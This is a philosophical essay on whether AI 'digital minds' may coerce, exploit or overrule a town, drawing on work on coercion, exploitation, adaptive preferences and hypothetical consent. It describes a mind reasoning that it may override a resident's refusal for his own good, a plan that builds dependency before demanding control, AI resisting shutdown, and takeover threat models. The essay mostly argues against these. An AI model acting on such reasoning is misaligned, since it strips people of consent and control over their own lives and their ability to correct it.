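Ordinary offers have much the same form as threats. A robber will hurt you unless you hand over your money, just as a travel agent will withhold a holiday unless you do. Nozick separates them with a baseline, which is the normal or expected course of events. People who keep their money don't normally get hurt, so the robber proposes to make his victim worse off than normal. But they don't normally get free holidays, so a travel agent who withholds one leaves them no worse off than normal and is only making an offer.

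Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat can depend on whether the baseline is what we predict would otherwise happen or what morality requires. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to spare him if he does a certain task. This is an offer compared with the beating the slave would usually get, but a threat by the moral baseline, because nobody should beat him at all. Nozick suggests that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers, which makes this proposal a threat. Alan Wertheimer always uses a moral baseline. In his view, a proposal coerces someone if refusing would leave her worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice but to give in.

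The digital minds' first proposal to the town is an offer by all of these tests, because residents who refuse it keep their council and their old clinic. Doubling the proposed income would not change this, since the tests depend only on what happens to those who refuse.

Joel Feinberg argued that offers can coerce. In his best-known example, a millionaire will pay for an operation that would save a woman's child, but only if she becomes his mistress. Feinberg calls this offer coercive even though it gives her an option she didn't have before. In his account, a coercer gains control over someone's options so that she can't refuse him without suffering an outcome she dreads, and the pressure is great enough to make her choice unfree.

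The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that measuring coercion by how much pressure a person feels has awkward results. An extremely tempting offer could count as coercive, and so could a threat to pat someone on the back if she were terrified of it. Feinberg's example is persuasive mainly because the woman's child will die if she refuses. A resident with a sick child and no other source of treatment is in a similar position, but one who would simply enjoy a larger income is not.

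### Whether large payments distort judgement

The evidence on undue inducement comes mostly from medical research, where ethics committees worry that a large payment will make volunteers overlook the risks. Scott Halpern and colleagues tested this in two real trials by randomly varying the payment for joining. One trial was meant to help 654 people with depression stop smoking, and the other to encourage 642 hospital patients to walk. If money made people overlook risks, volunteers' sense of the risk should have affected their decisions less as the payment rose.

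Physician's Weekly reports that 22% agreed to join the smoking trial without payment and 36% at the smallest payment. Payment made no clear difference to enrolment in the walking trial. *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* (2026), a later analysis, repeats the original conclusion that the payments were neither undue nor unjust inducements in either trial. Unjust inducements would have drawn in poorer people disproportionately. But help with smoking and walking is not especially dangerous, so these trials could reveal little about how people respond to money when the risks are serious.

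A large payment can also make people wary. *Informative inducement* (Cryder, London and colleagues, 2010) reports three online experiments on how payment affects people's interest in a study and their sense of its risks. Cryder told St. Louis Public Radio that people thought higher-paying studies were riskier and considered the information about them more carefully. Residents might likewise wonder what the digital minds know about the town's land that makes it worth so much. This protection would be weak against a good forecaster, which could work out what sum would arouse suspicion and offer slightly less.

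Ambuehl (2024), in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, studied what information people seek once they know the payment. He offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects, such as mealworms and mole crickets. Of these students, 400 could first choose between a video of reasons to eat insects and a video of reasons not to. In this group, 81.2% of those offered $3 chose the encouraging video, compared with 88.7% of those offered $30.

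After deciding, the students had to look at, touch and smell the insects, and then name the lowest payment they would accept. A student who had agreed to $30 but now wanted $45 had made a $15 mistake. About a fifth of the choices at $3 were such mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30. Ambuehl then allowed for the possibility that the payment had influenced the prices students named afterwards. With this adjustment, the higher payment increased losses as well as gains. But however heavily he weighted the losses, it never made sense to allow the deal at $3 and forbid it at $30.

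In a second experiment, 58 students in Germany decided whether to take a 50% risk of losing €100 in return for a payment of €20 to €80. They could consult a Bold Advisor, which always recommended taking the risk when it was safe and sometimes when it wasn't, or a Cautious Advisor, which always recommended against the risk when it wasn't safe and sometimes when it was. Students chose the Bold Advisor 29.7% of the time when the payment was €30 or less and 47.4% of the time when it was €70 or more. With the larger payments they also became too optimistic, estimating an average 56.6% chance of avoiding the loss, but they made only slightly more mistakes.

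Ambuehl explains that a perfectly rational person would also seek more encouragement when the payment is high. As the payment rises, a person loses more by wrongly refusing and less by wrongly accepting, so it makes sense to consult the source that is better at preventing a wrong refusal. He adds that an offer that really is too good to refuse isn't an undue inducement, because the complaint applies only to people who would have refused with a clear head.

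Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, think the usual focus on risk misses a more serious worry. Someone might fully understand a trial and strongly object to joining because she distrusts the researchers, yet be unable to turn down the money. Al and colleagues would doubt that she joined voluntarily if her decision failed Christman's test of alienation. They tentatively suggest a limit of €100 on payments meant purely as incentives, and they would look for high rates of regret and dropout as signs of trouble. Residents who had agreed to a permanent transfer couldn't drop out, so only their regret could be measured, and the digital minds might be able to influence that too.

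### From hundreds of dollars to an income for life

The sums in these experiments are tiny by comparison. *The effectiveness of incentives for research participation*, a meta-analysis, covers payments from $2 to $500. If the digital minds paid each resident $20,000 a year for 40 years, the total would be $800,000, 1,600 times the largest of these payments. Direct evidence is limited even for modest sums, since *Research exploring monetary incentives for recruiting and retaining participants* found that only 17 of 145 studies examined whether money compromised people's decisions.

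Ambuehl's explanation should hold for much larger payments. If refusing by mistake would cost a resident $800,000, she has good reason to look for evidence in favour of accepting. But residents depend on one another to find problems with the terms. If everyone in a town of 10,000 looks for reasons to accept, they could all miss a serious flaw, even though each of them is being sensible.

Ambuehl's measure of a mistake is harder to apply to the town. His students could inspect the insects before naming a new price, and the worst they faced was eating something unpleasant. Nobody can try out a permanent loss of self-government, and by the time residents understand what it is like, they may have adapted to it. The experiments are therefore a reason to doubt that generous payment generally makes people foolish, but they provide almost no evidence of how often people would regret a deal like the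 town's. Ambuehl wants further research on autonomy and consent, which his measure of welfare does not cover.

### A price of 12 for something worth a million

A resident who judged the offer perfectly could still object that its terms were unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and notes that both sides may gain from it. If a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water, the hiker is much better off than he would be without the water but worse off than he would be at a fair price.

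Suppose that the town would accept any payment worth more than 10 for the transfer, and that control of the town is worth 1,000,000 to the digital minds. They agree on a price of 12. The town gains 2 and the digital minds gain 999,988. Philosophers have proposed several standards of a fair price, which give very different answers:

| Standard | Price | Town's gain | Digital minds' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
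| The price agreed | 12 | 2 | 999,988 |
| Equal split of the gains | 500,005 | 499,995 | 499,995 |
| Nash bargaining, if extra money matters less and less to the town | 333,340 | 333,330 | 666,660 |
| Basic needs, if meeting them costs 50 | 50 | 40 | 999,950 |
| Competitive market, if a rival buyer would pay 900,000 | 900,000 | 899,990 | 100,000 |
| Competitive market, if a similar town would accept 11 | 11 | 1 | 999,989 |

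The Nash solution is the price that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains in satisfaction. If satisfaction rises in proportion to money on both sides, they split the total equally. The table uses a different assumption, that the town's satisfaction rises with the square root of its gain, so the first few units matter most to it. The town then gets only a third of the total, so its greater need for the money reduces its share.

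Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder both defend the basic-needs standard, which is easiest to apply to wages. It doesn't help much in judging trades between rich people, who can also treat each other unfairly. Wertheimer's standard is the price in a hypothetical competitive market where nobody takes advantage of the other side's ignorance or desperation. That price could be far above 12 if other digital minds wanted the town, or below 12 if many towns were competing to sell.

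Someone can get most of the gain from a deal and still be exploited. If the hiker values his life at $1 million and the water costs the seller almost nothing, the hiker gets 99.9% of the total gain, yet the seller takes unfair advantage of him. Similarly, residents whose lives depended on the digital minds' medicine could get nearly all of the measured gain and still have a complaint.

The digital minds' ability to forecast strengthens the complaint. Benjamin Ferguson argues that an unfair trade is exploitative only if the party who benefits from the unfairness believes, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs the other. Human traders often don't know who is getting the better deal, because neither knows the worst terms the other would accept. The digital minds can work out that the town would settle for 10 and set the price just above it. John Locke thought it unjust to charge the captain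 of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100. A trader that could predict the worst terms each customer would accept could take similar advantage of all of them.

### Whether an unfair deal can be worse than no deal

A well-known defence of the price of 12 is that the digital minds may have been entitled to leave the town alone, in which case it would have gained nothing. Instead, the town agreed to the price and gained 2. Matt Zwolinski uses similar reasoning to defend people who sell generators at inflated prices after a natural disaster. We don't usually blame people who stay at home and sell nothing, so it seems odd to blame someone who comes to sell and leaves the buyer better off.

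Wertheimer called the principle behind this defence the non-worseness claim. It holds that dealing with someone cannot be worse than not dealing, if one has a right not to deal and the deal benefits both sides, has their consent and harms nobody else. Wertheimer rejected the claim, as most writers on exploitation do. One alternative is that people may refuse to deal, but must deal fairly if they do. A post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians suggests another, that neglect is worse than we thought. If the digital minds could provide medicine with almost no sacrifice, perhaps they never had a right to leave the town without it.

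*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* takes the defence further, arguing that people in many standard cases of exploitation give valid consent, and that if valid consent makes a deal permissible, the exploitation isn't wrong. One could reply that consent removes only some complaints. By selling at 12, the town gives up any complaint that the digital minds took control without permission, but it need not have accepted that 12 was a fair price. Similarly, if you and a friend agree that you will borrow money from them at a ruinous interest rate, you may still have a complaint about the rate.

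One can also think a deal is wrong without thinking that anyone should stop it. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* defends such a position about sweatshops, where closing the factory could leave the workers with nothing. In the town's case, this would be a reason to bargain for better terms before banning the deal. The nonworseness claim may not apply to the town, though, since the transfer would bind 1,000 residents who object and who would not clearly be better off.

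### Contracts that keep the peace

Trade with AI systems might be worth encouraging even when one side gains more than the other. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that the law should let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Their argument concerns systems that are at least as capable as humans and have goals that humans don't fully share. It doesn't require these systems to be conscious.

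They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Under present law, a company owns its AI system and has an incentive to switch it off or retrain it if the system's goals are even partly wrong. The system therefore has a reason to resist, which gives humans a stronger reason to act first. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't solve this, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue. A human promise not to switch AI systems off has a similar weakness, since humans cannot credibly commit to keeping it as the systems become more capable.

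Small trades are easier to enforce. Humans might supply computing power in exchange for a treatment for a deadly cancer, and then make another trade the next week. Each exchange leaves both sides better off, and the prospect of many more can become worth more than victory. If an attack would bring the digital minds 100 once, while trade brought them 6 a year, then over 20 years they would get 120 by trading. (These figures are only an illustration.)

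Salib and Goldstein think people could have something to sell even if AI systems were better at every task. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can do research worth 1,000 or care work worth 50, and that a person can do care work worth 20. The system loses 950 if it spends the hour on care instead of research, so it does better by paying people to do the care work. People would then have work, but not necessarily a wage they can live on.

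The argument depends on trade continuing, so it gives little support to the town's transfer. Once the town had permanently given up control of its land, energy and laws, it would have much less to sell, and the digital minds would have less reason to keep it content. An extremely unequal price might also give the humans less reason to keep the peace, since a town that has gained 2 from trade has little to lose by breaking off relations. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that conflict could still arise in many ways even with these rights.

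### The offer after the first one

A fair and welcome first offer can still make the next one hard to refuse. Suppose self-government with the old clinic is worth 100 a year to the town, and the transfer, with the digital minds' services, would be worth 90. The town would refuse the transfer. But the digital minds first offer the services free for five years without requiring the transfer. This is worth 120 a year, so the town accepts. Patients leave the old clinic, and it closes.

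In year five the digital minds make the town choose between accepting the transfer and losing the services. Self-government without a clinic is worth only 60 to the town, so it now accepts the transfer, which is worth 90. Both decisions were sensible when the town made them, and its preferences never changed. The town gained 100 in total during the five free years, but it then loses 10 a year compared with where it began, so it will be worse off overall from year sixteen.

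Residents also make one another worse off. If the old clinic needs 4,000 patients to stay open, then once more than 6,000 residents have switched, the rest lose it whether or not they wanted the new services. The first offer therefore harmed some people who never accepted it, which is another reason the non-worseness claim might not cover it.

Whether the second proposal is a threat depends on the baseline. After five years, residents expect the free services to continue, so the proposal would make them worse off than the predictive baseline. By the moral baseline it may be only an offer, since the digital minds promised nothing beyond year five. Under Nozick's rule, the relevant baseline is the one residents prefer, which makes the proposal a threat. But this seems to penalise the digital minds for their earlier generosity. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout, describes Harry Frankfurt's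 objection that a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than before without threatening them. One could say the same of digital minds that start charging for something they used to give away.

In *Coercive Wage Offers*, David Zimmerman proposes a test that would depend on why the town has no alternative. He imagines a destitute person on an island who is offered a job at a bare living wage. If the employer is also stopping anyone from building boats, Zimmerman thinks the offer is coercive, because we should compare it with what the person could have had without that interference. Suppose the digital minds had hired every local doctor to keep any other clinic from opening. We should then compare the transfer with self-government and a clinic, at 100, and it falls short of that. If the clinic closed only because patients preferred the free one, the proposal would not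 be coercive by Zimmerman's test, although the digital minds might still be exploiting the town.

Joan McGregor puts less weight on how the weaker party became weak. In her account, coercion occurs when the weaker party depends on the stronger one, the stronger party controls whether the weaker suffers some serious evil, and the stronger party takes advantage of this. The digital minds' second proposal fits that description if no one else can provide medical care, even though their first proposal did not.

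The town could have protected itself by paying to keep the old clinic open while residents used the free services. If this had cost 15 a year, residents would have been at 105, still better off than before, and in year five they could have refused the transfer and gone back to 100. But each resident would have been paying for a clinic she didn't use, and the longer the free services went well, the harder it would have been to justify the expense.

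## Overruling people because their preferences are adapted

The digital minds might not wait five years for approval. They could instead question the refusals they would get today. Consider Owen, a resident who has had a painful hip for fifteen years. The town's old clinic can't replace it, and he tells everyone that it hardly bothers him. He opposes the transfer because he likes having a say in how the town is run. A digital mind that wants the best for him might reason as follows:

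1. Owen refuses because he has adapted to pain and poor medical care.
2. Adapted preferences carry less weight than others.
3. The mind may therefore act for Owen's good without his agreement.

Overruling people because their preferences are adapted would be paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing someone's choice for their own good. Most of the philosophers below were writing about governments, aid agencies and doctors, so applying their views to digital minds is an inference.

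### Diagnosing someone else's preferences

Serene Khader writes about institutions that try to help poor and oppressed women. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if it was formed in conditions that are bad for flourishing, and if we believe the person might give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Unlike Elster, she doesn't require the preference to be irrational or its cause unconscious. Owen's neglect of his hip might qualify, but his wish to help run the town probably wouldn't, because it is consistent with basic flourishing.

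Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make. The first is to assume that a choice among bad options shows what someone wants most, as an observer of Mill's polygamous wives might. The second is to treat flourishing as a single quantity and overlook the trade-offs that circumstances force on people. Khader's example is a woman who risks catching HIV from her husband because she could lose her income and her safety if she angered him. The third is to mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation, as a digital mind might if it saw Owen's committee work only as wasted evenings.

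Uma Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, criticises two imaginary figures in Western discussions of women elsewhere. The prisoner of patriarchy follows its customs only because others force her to, while the dupe of patriarchy believes in them completely. Narayan thinks most real women are neither. The Pirzada women she discusses complain that the burqa makes them faint in the heat and trip into drains. But they value their families' approval, and some like being able to slip off to the cinema without their husbands recognising them. Narayan compares such choices to accepting a bundle when one wants only some of its contents but lacks the power to separate them.

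Owen might like a new hip but reject the offer because the digital minds will provide one only if they also get permanent control of the town. They chose to tie the two together, and anyone who diagnoses his refusal by looking only at his psychology misses that. Alison Jaggar similarly criticizes Western philosophers who blame local cultures for the suffering of women in poor countries and overlook what Western governments and companies have contributed to it.

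A digital mind with an accurate model of Owen could avoid some of these errors. It might know how he would rank options that nobody has ever offered him. But better predictions wouldn't show whether an evening on a committee is part of a good life, and they wouldn't make the digital mind impartial about an arrangement that benefits it.

### Whose word counts

People who hear that someone's preferences are adapted may stop believing what she says about her own life. Elizabeth Barnes argues in *Precis of The Minority Body* that this happens to disabled people. In her view, physical disability does not by itself make a life better or worse. When disabled people say they value being disabled, critics reply that they have merely adapted. Barnes thinks that reply is usually unjustified, and that habitually making it is a testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads people to believe a speaker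 less than they should.

*What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?* (Marsh, 2019) recounts Barnes's further objection that the same reasoning could be used to dismiss a gay person who says he is happy being gay. Marsh thinks Barnes overstates the point, but it does apply to the town. If the mind gives Owen's refusal less weight because he adapted to a poor clinic, it should also give less weight to a year-five approval from a resident who has adapted to life without local politics. Discounting only the refusals would mean selecting the answers it wanted.

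Marsh accepts that disabled people are good authorities on whether they are happy and whether they value being disabled. But he thinks their experience is weaker evidence of how they would have fared without the disability, since many have never lived without it. Hearing people who feel sure they would be less happy if they were deaf have the same problem. Similarly, Owen knows whether he values having a say, but he may be wrong about how happy he would be after the transfer. The digital mind may know more about that and so have something worth telling him.

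It would need evidence about Owen in particular. In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo (2021) argues that neither main account of adaptive preferences, one based on autonomy and one on well-being, supports a blanket claim that adaptation distorts disabled people's views of their own lives.

### What a discounted refusal permits

Suppose the mind is right that Owen has adapted. Enoch doesn't think adaptation alone makes a choice less worthy of protection. If medical care was poor only because the town is remote, Owen's refusal deserves the same protection as any other. But suppose a corrupt council stole the clinic's money for years, and this injustice shaped what Owen wants. We normally have a reason not to interfere with people's choices because those choices express their own commitments. Enoch concludes that in a case like this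 the reason weakens and may even disappear, and he calls this conclusion dangerous. He compares it to helping a friend with a somewhat ill-conceived project. You may have reason to help because it is your friend's project, but less reason if he wants it only because others treated him unjustly.

Enoch insists this gives nobody a reason to interfere and only removes one barrier to doing so. Interventions are still burdensome and often only partly succeed, and outsiders find it hard to tell how far injustice shaped a preference. Interventions may also violate the person's sovereignty. Even if a Mormon wife's consent to a polygamous marriage falls short on non-alienation, Enoch thinks refusing to take her choice seriously seems to violate her sovereignty. The same would be true of Owen if the mind overruled him. Enoch leaves open how much sovereignty weighs against other values, but suggests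 that when it is the only autonomy-based objection left, we could perhaps be somewhat more lenient about what can outweigh it.

The mind's reasoning also has a gap, because the mind needs Owen's permission and a defective refusal does not give it. If injustice has distorted his judgement so badly that his refusal means little, the same would be true of his agreement, and the mind would have no more right to act than before it asked. Medical practice likewise protects uninformed refusals.

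Khader denies that adaptive preferences show a lack of autonomy, partly because treating them as if they did would encourage people to abandon their existing values. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that she infers what people's preferences are like from how we ought to treat people. The objection seems fair because, as Enoch remarks about his own view, the harm of announcing a conclusion isn't a reason to disbelieve it, even if it is a reason to keep quiet.

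Khader's practical advice can survive the criticism. She wants institutions to begin with a vague, minimal idea of flourishing and to work out with the people concerned what it requires and what should change. Someone who thought Owen's preferences lacked autonomy could still follow this advice with him. It is less clear that a digital mind could, because if it can predict each of his replies and persuade him better than any person could, it may be able to lead the discussion to a conclusion it chose in advance.

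Jessica Begon suggests a more modest use for the label. A preference can be a poor guide to what society owes someone without being irrational or a poor guide to her interests. Owen's contentment, for example, doesn't show that he has no claim to a new hip. The mind could ignore his contentment when working out what he is entitled to, but Owen could still decline it.

### When the other party does know better

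Paternalism between adults is often insulting. Jonathan Quong argues that a paternalist acts on a negative judgement about another adult's ability to run her own life, and so fails to treat her as free and equal. Seana Shiffrin objects when people think their judgement is better than another person's and so substitute it for hers on a matter that is properly hers to control. A colleague who changes your lunch order to a salad does both. This is annoying partly because she probably knows no more than you do about how you should live.

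Shiffrin's objection applies even if a digital mind's low opinion of Owen's judgement is correct, because it depends on people having sovereignty over some matters, not on their being good at managing them. An accountant who is much better with money than you are still may not move your savings without asking, because the savings are yours to control. Paternalism can therefore wrong people even when it expresses a true belief about them, so a digital mind's better judgement is not enough to justify overruling them.

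Quong's objection also holds if being free and equal requires only enough ability to form and revise a plan for one's life. Narayan sets such a threshold for protection from state coercion. She argues that a choice is autonomous enough if the person is a normal adult with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody has coerced them outright. Owen passes this test no matter how clever the digital minds are.

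Parents' authority over toddlers doesn't depend only on how much more capable the parents are. Toddlers can't yet make lasting plans, and good parents hand over control as their children learn to. One could object that the gap between Owen and a digital mind might be wider than the gap between a toddler and a parent, but Owen already has plans, and he doesn't lose the ability to make them when something cleverer arrives. Still, this doesn't explain why the threshold for making one's own decisions should be at the level of a normal human adult. A sceptic could say that people put it there because they had never met anyone more capable.

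### Raz's service conception of authority

Joseph Raz's theory of authority seems more favourable to the digital mind. In his service conception, one party normally has authority over a person if he would act on the reasons that already apply to him better by following its directives than by judging for himself.

Suppose Owen makes the right choice in 6 out of 10 medical decisions and the mind would make it in 9. (These numbers and those below are invented.) If he follows the mind only when he already agrees with it, he will still get 6 right. To get 9, he has to let its directives replace his own assessment. This is why Raz thinks someone under a legitimate authority should not simply weigh its directive alongside all his other reasons.

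Raz later made explicit a further condition: acting correctly on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. The dose of an anaesthetic plausibly meets this condition, but whom to marry doesn't, and arguably neither does whether to keep governing oneself. Raz also held that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Residents can see whether the digital minds' treatments work, but they may be unable to check whether the minds would use permanent control over energy and law well.

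The digital mind might be right about most things without being entitled to decide which matters Owen should settle for himself. If it did decide this, it could nearly always point out that Owen's choice was worse than its own and conclude that the matter should not be left to him. Even where the mind has authority in Raz's sense, it would need a further argument to show that it may force Owen to comply.

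### The case for stepping in

Intervention is easiest to defend when the stakes are high and people oppose it because of the same harm it would end. Suppose 200 residents will die over the next ten years from conditions that the digital minds could treat. After years of neglect, they have learned to ignore their symptoms, and they reject the transfer partly because they no longer expect medicine to help them much. Respecting their refusals would let an old injustice go on harming them. Enoch says that accepting a person's choice doesn't show her respect if she made it only because of preferences that her oppressors implanted. He also points out that erring on the side of non-interference isn't always safer. Khader admits that some people don't prefer to flourish and are difficult cases for her theory.

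A better way for the digital minds to save these people is to offer treatment to anyone who wants it, without asking the town for anything. Narayan distinguishes between improving women's options and using force to stop them from following a custom. She opposes compulsory unveiling partly because it exposes women to state surveillance and terror, and she asks her American readers to imagine police chasing women who wear make-up. Such policies can greatly reduce women's present liberty for the sake of autonomy they might have later. Enoch similarly suggests that by the time a woman has to decide whether to starve herself for her husband, the state has already failed her by not providing better options.

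If most of the 200 accept free treatment, the case for force applies only to the few who refuse it after hearing what it would do. A brief intervention may sometimes be justified. Mill thought it right to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But a digital mind would usually have time to give a warning, and someone who understands the warning and crosses anyway knows the bridge is unsafe.

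A general policy of overruling people is harder to justify than a single rescue. If the minds overruled each of 10,000 residents once a month and were right 99% of the time, they would make 1,200 mistakes a year. The residents would probably make many more on their own, so the minds could defend the policy as more accurate. But residents who have the final say can notice their mistakes and change course. Under the policy, if a resident complained about a mistake, the minds might treat her complaint as further evidence that her preferences were adapted.

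### Power in kind hands

A mind that overruled people would leave them with less power even if it never made mistakes. Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways AI systems might disempower humans. Domination is illegitimate power to get people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build good lives, for example by finding food and shelter or forming relationships. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

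Bales assumes AI systems that are indifferent to human flourishing, so a benevolent mind is not his main case. A benevolent mind could disenfranchise the town while making Owen more capable. He would be able to walk further and see his friends more often, but he would have no influence over local law. A test based only on how well residents could live day to day would not detect this loss of influence.

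Power over people doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and which positions they fill. The players consent to this, and the coach uses the power to help them. A mind that overruled Owen might care about him as much as the coach cares about the players, but it wouldn't have his consent. Bales stays mostly neutral about what makes power illegitimate, but he thinks it plausibly matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests or without being responsive to them. A mind that can dismiss any refusal as an adaptation has that kind of power, even if it never acts badly.

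Bales mentions in passing that AI systems could gain power over civilisation indirectly, by shaping what people want and believe. He doesn't count this as disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar issues. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extremely strong powers, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

### What people ask of AI systems

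*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries to an earlier survey that asked them to describe how an AI language model should behave. One category covered AI that is biased or influences its users, and the paper recorded whether people asked for these qualities or rejected them. Truthfulness, at 49%, was the only value that at least a quarter of respondents requested.

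People who didn't mention influence may still object to it. The answers averaged 40 words, and respondents typically spent 13 minutes on about twenty questions, so they mostly wrote whatever came to mind first. The respondents were also English-speaking online workers, and the question was about language models, not minds that might overrule them.

Some respondents wanted guardrails, the limits that developers place on what an AI system will say or do, while others regarded them as censorship. Many also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. That distinction is useful in Owen's case. If he asks a digital mind to nag him about his hip, the nagging isn't paternalism, but it might be if he had told it to stop.

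Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a meta-analysis by Jussupow and colleagues finding that people prefer systems with limited agency that act as advisers. People also favour human involvement even without evidence that it improves the outcome, which suggests that some of them value having the final say for its own sake. A digital mind could reply that they want this only because they grew up with machines that gave bad advice, and it might be right about some of them. But it could give the same kind of explanation for any objection to being overruled, so the explanation alone isn't a good reason to give an objection less weight.

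## Consent people would give if they were better informed

A digital mind that accepted it had no right to overrule Owen could still argue that he would agree to the transfer if he knew everything it knows, and that this is as good as his actual agreement. Philosophers use the term hypothetical consent for the agreement someone would give under conditions that don't hold. If those conditions include being better informed or more rational, the consent is also idealised.

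### Evidence, fairness and substitution

Doctors often use hypothetical consent as evidence of what a patient wants. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, starts with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion to survive. She would surely agree to it if she were awake, and that may be enough to let the doctors go ahead. They are estimating what she herself wants, so they would change their estimate if they found she carried a card to refuse transfusions.

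In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls tested whether a society's rules are fair by asking which principles people would agree to if they didn't know whether they would be rich or poor, talented or untalented. Nobody in that position could tailor the rules to suit themselves. We could test the town's deal similarly by asking what terms the two sides would accept if neither knew which side it would be on. Cautious parties would probably reject the price of 12, which leaves the town with almost none of the gain.

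The digital mind's claim about Owen is of a third kind, because it uses an imagined yes in place of asking him, or in place of the no he has already given. Ronald Dworkin's objection to Rawls applies most clearly here. Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. If I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, before I learned it was valuable, you can't make me sell it at that price on Wednesday. Enoch isn't sure the objection is fair to Rawls, but he takes the general worry seriously. Consent is a power, and a power normally has to be used before it changes anything.

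### When an imagined yes can stand in for a real one

Whether a hypothetical version of something is good enough depends on why we want the real thing. Hypothetical water, for example, is useless to a thirsty person. Enoch therefore starts with the purpose of actual consent, which he says is to protect both non-alienation (living by one's own deep commitments) and sovereignty (having the last word). He thinks hypothetical consent can sometimes serve non-alienation, but never sovereignty.

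Enoch's argument about non-alienation compares two more unconscious patients who need blood: a woman whose Christian Science faith forbids transfusions, and a man who is terrified of needles and wishes he weren't. Neither would have agreed if awake. Enoch thinks doctors may still treat the man, but that treating the woman is at least more troubling. She would refuse because of a commitment close to the centre of who she is, whereas he sees his fear as something to overcome.

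Asking what the patients would want if they were rational doesn't explain this difference. Enoch supposes that, if they were rational, the man would lose his fear and the woman would lose her faith, and the difference between them remains. This should make us suspicious of a digital mind that describes what Owen would want if he were more rational, because making him more rational might remove the commitments that hypothetical consent is supposed to respect.

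Another objection is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. The first patient would agree because she wants to live, so we could cite that wish and leave consent out. Enoch replies by comparing consent to solubility. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and for some purposes we only need to know that it is soluble. Likewise, the patient might agree out of love of life, duty to her family or a desire to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor needn't care which. Enoch admits that this reply is weaker when we ask what she would agree to if she were rational, because we are then already asking what good reasons there are.

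Sovereignty, by contrast, is about who decides. If Enoch's daughter won't pass him the salt because she is worried about his health, it doesn't matter that he would have decided differently under other conditions, because the decision is his. Political authority is also largely a matter of sovereignty. Enoch says a dictatorship whose policies matched everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship, and he considers hypothetical consent hopeless as a basis for legitimate government.

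If he is right, no forecast of what better-informed residents would want can authorise the transfer of local law. The forecast might still show that the transfer suits them, which would count in its favour if they also voted for it. But it can show this only if there is a fact about what a better-informed resident would want.

### The fully informed adviser

Information often seems to improve what people want. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) describes a thirsty man who stops wanting the liquid in a glass when he learns that it is poison. Peter Railton built a theory of a person's good on changes like this. In his example, Lonnie is ill and dehydrated in a foreign country and craves milk, which would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew everything about his condition would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. The informed Lonnie acts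 as an adviser because what he would want for himself may not suit someone who knows less.

In such theories, the adviser needs more than medical facts. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that the adviser must fully grasp, in imagination as well as intellect, the various ways the person's life could go. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes this ideal as a bird's-eye view that includes how each possible life would look to the person living it.

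David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that any one person could have that fully informed view. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Suppose a woman loves her town partly because she has never imagined living anywhere else. An adviser who remembers a thousand other lives can't know what that is like. The adviser could try out each life without remembering the others and get all the memories back at the end, but she would then be comparing the lives with memories the woman will never have.

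Rosati also questions the adviser's authority. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati argues that the theory ties a person to their current motives, even though these may conflict with their ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that those ideals can count among the person's motives. That may answer Rosati's objection about ideals, but the adviser might still end up with concerns that the original person can't recognise.

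*On the limits of idealized values*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, takes this to an extreme. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons the present Joe can't understand. Joe would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass, but his enlarged self tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Joe can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or has just become alien. Owen would be in the same position if a digital mind told him what he would want after learning everything it knows.

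### Coherent extrapolated volition

The proposal closest to the digital minds' claim appeared earlier as an example of privileged reward. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were and had grown up farther together. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B.

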